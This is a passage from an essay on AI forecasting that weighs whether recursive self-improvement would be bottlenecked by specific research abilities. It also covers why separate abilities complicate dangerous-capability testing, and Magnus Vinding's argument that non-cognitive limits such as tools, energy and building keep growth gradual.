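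Alexander says that this makes an "intelligence explosion" a coherent idea but doesn't show that one will happen. In his example, opening the box takes strong hands, and strong legs don't help. Self-improvement likewise depends on the particular abilities that AI research requires, which suggests that forecasters should look for those abilities. A system weak at one of them, such as choosing which experiments to run, could be held back however good it was at the rest.

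AI systems could be harder to check if their abilities are separate. If a few core skills explained most of a system's results, testers could measure those skills and predict how dangerous it was. Otherwise, they would have to test each dangerous ability separately, because a low score for designing weapons would be little help in predicting whether the system could break into computers.

### Individual ability and the wider economy

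The philosopher Magnus Vinding offers a different reason to expect gradual change. He distinguishes an individual's cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The second also depends on tools, factories, energy and other people, all of which are needed, for example, to send a spacecraft to the moon.

Vinding contrasts two simple models of growth. In one, human cognitive ability is by far the main limit on technology, so once machines surpass people at enough cognitive tasks, the economy could double in months or weeks. In the other, cognitive ability is one limit among many, and growth continues roughly along existing trends. He prefers the second. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, so he attributes most of the growth since then to tools and culture. He also notes that computers have been superhuman at arithmetic and memory for decades,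 while average world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

The growth figures are weak evidence about present and future AI, because a machine that does only arithmetic leaves most of a job to people. Vinding's point about other limits is stronger. If a project takes ten months of thinking and ten months of building, instant thinking only halves the total time, whether the thinking depends on one core skill or a thousand. To save more time, AI would have to shorten the building as well, perhaps by designing better machines, and somebody would first have to make those machines.
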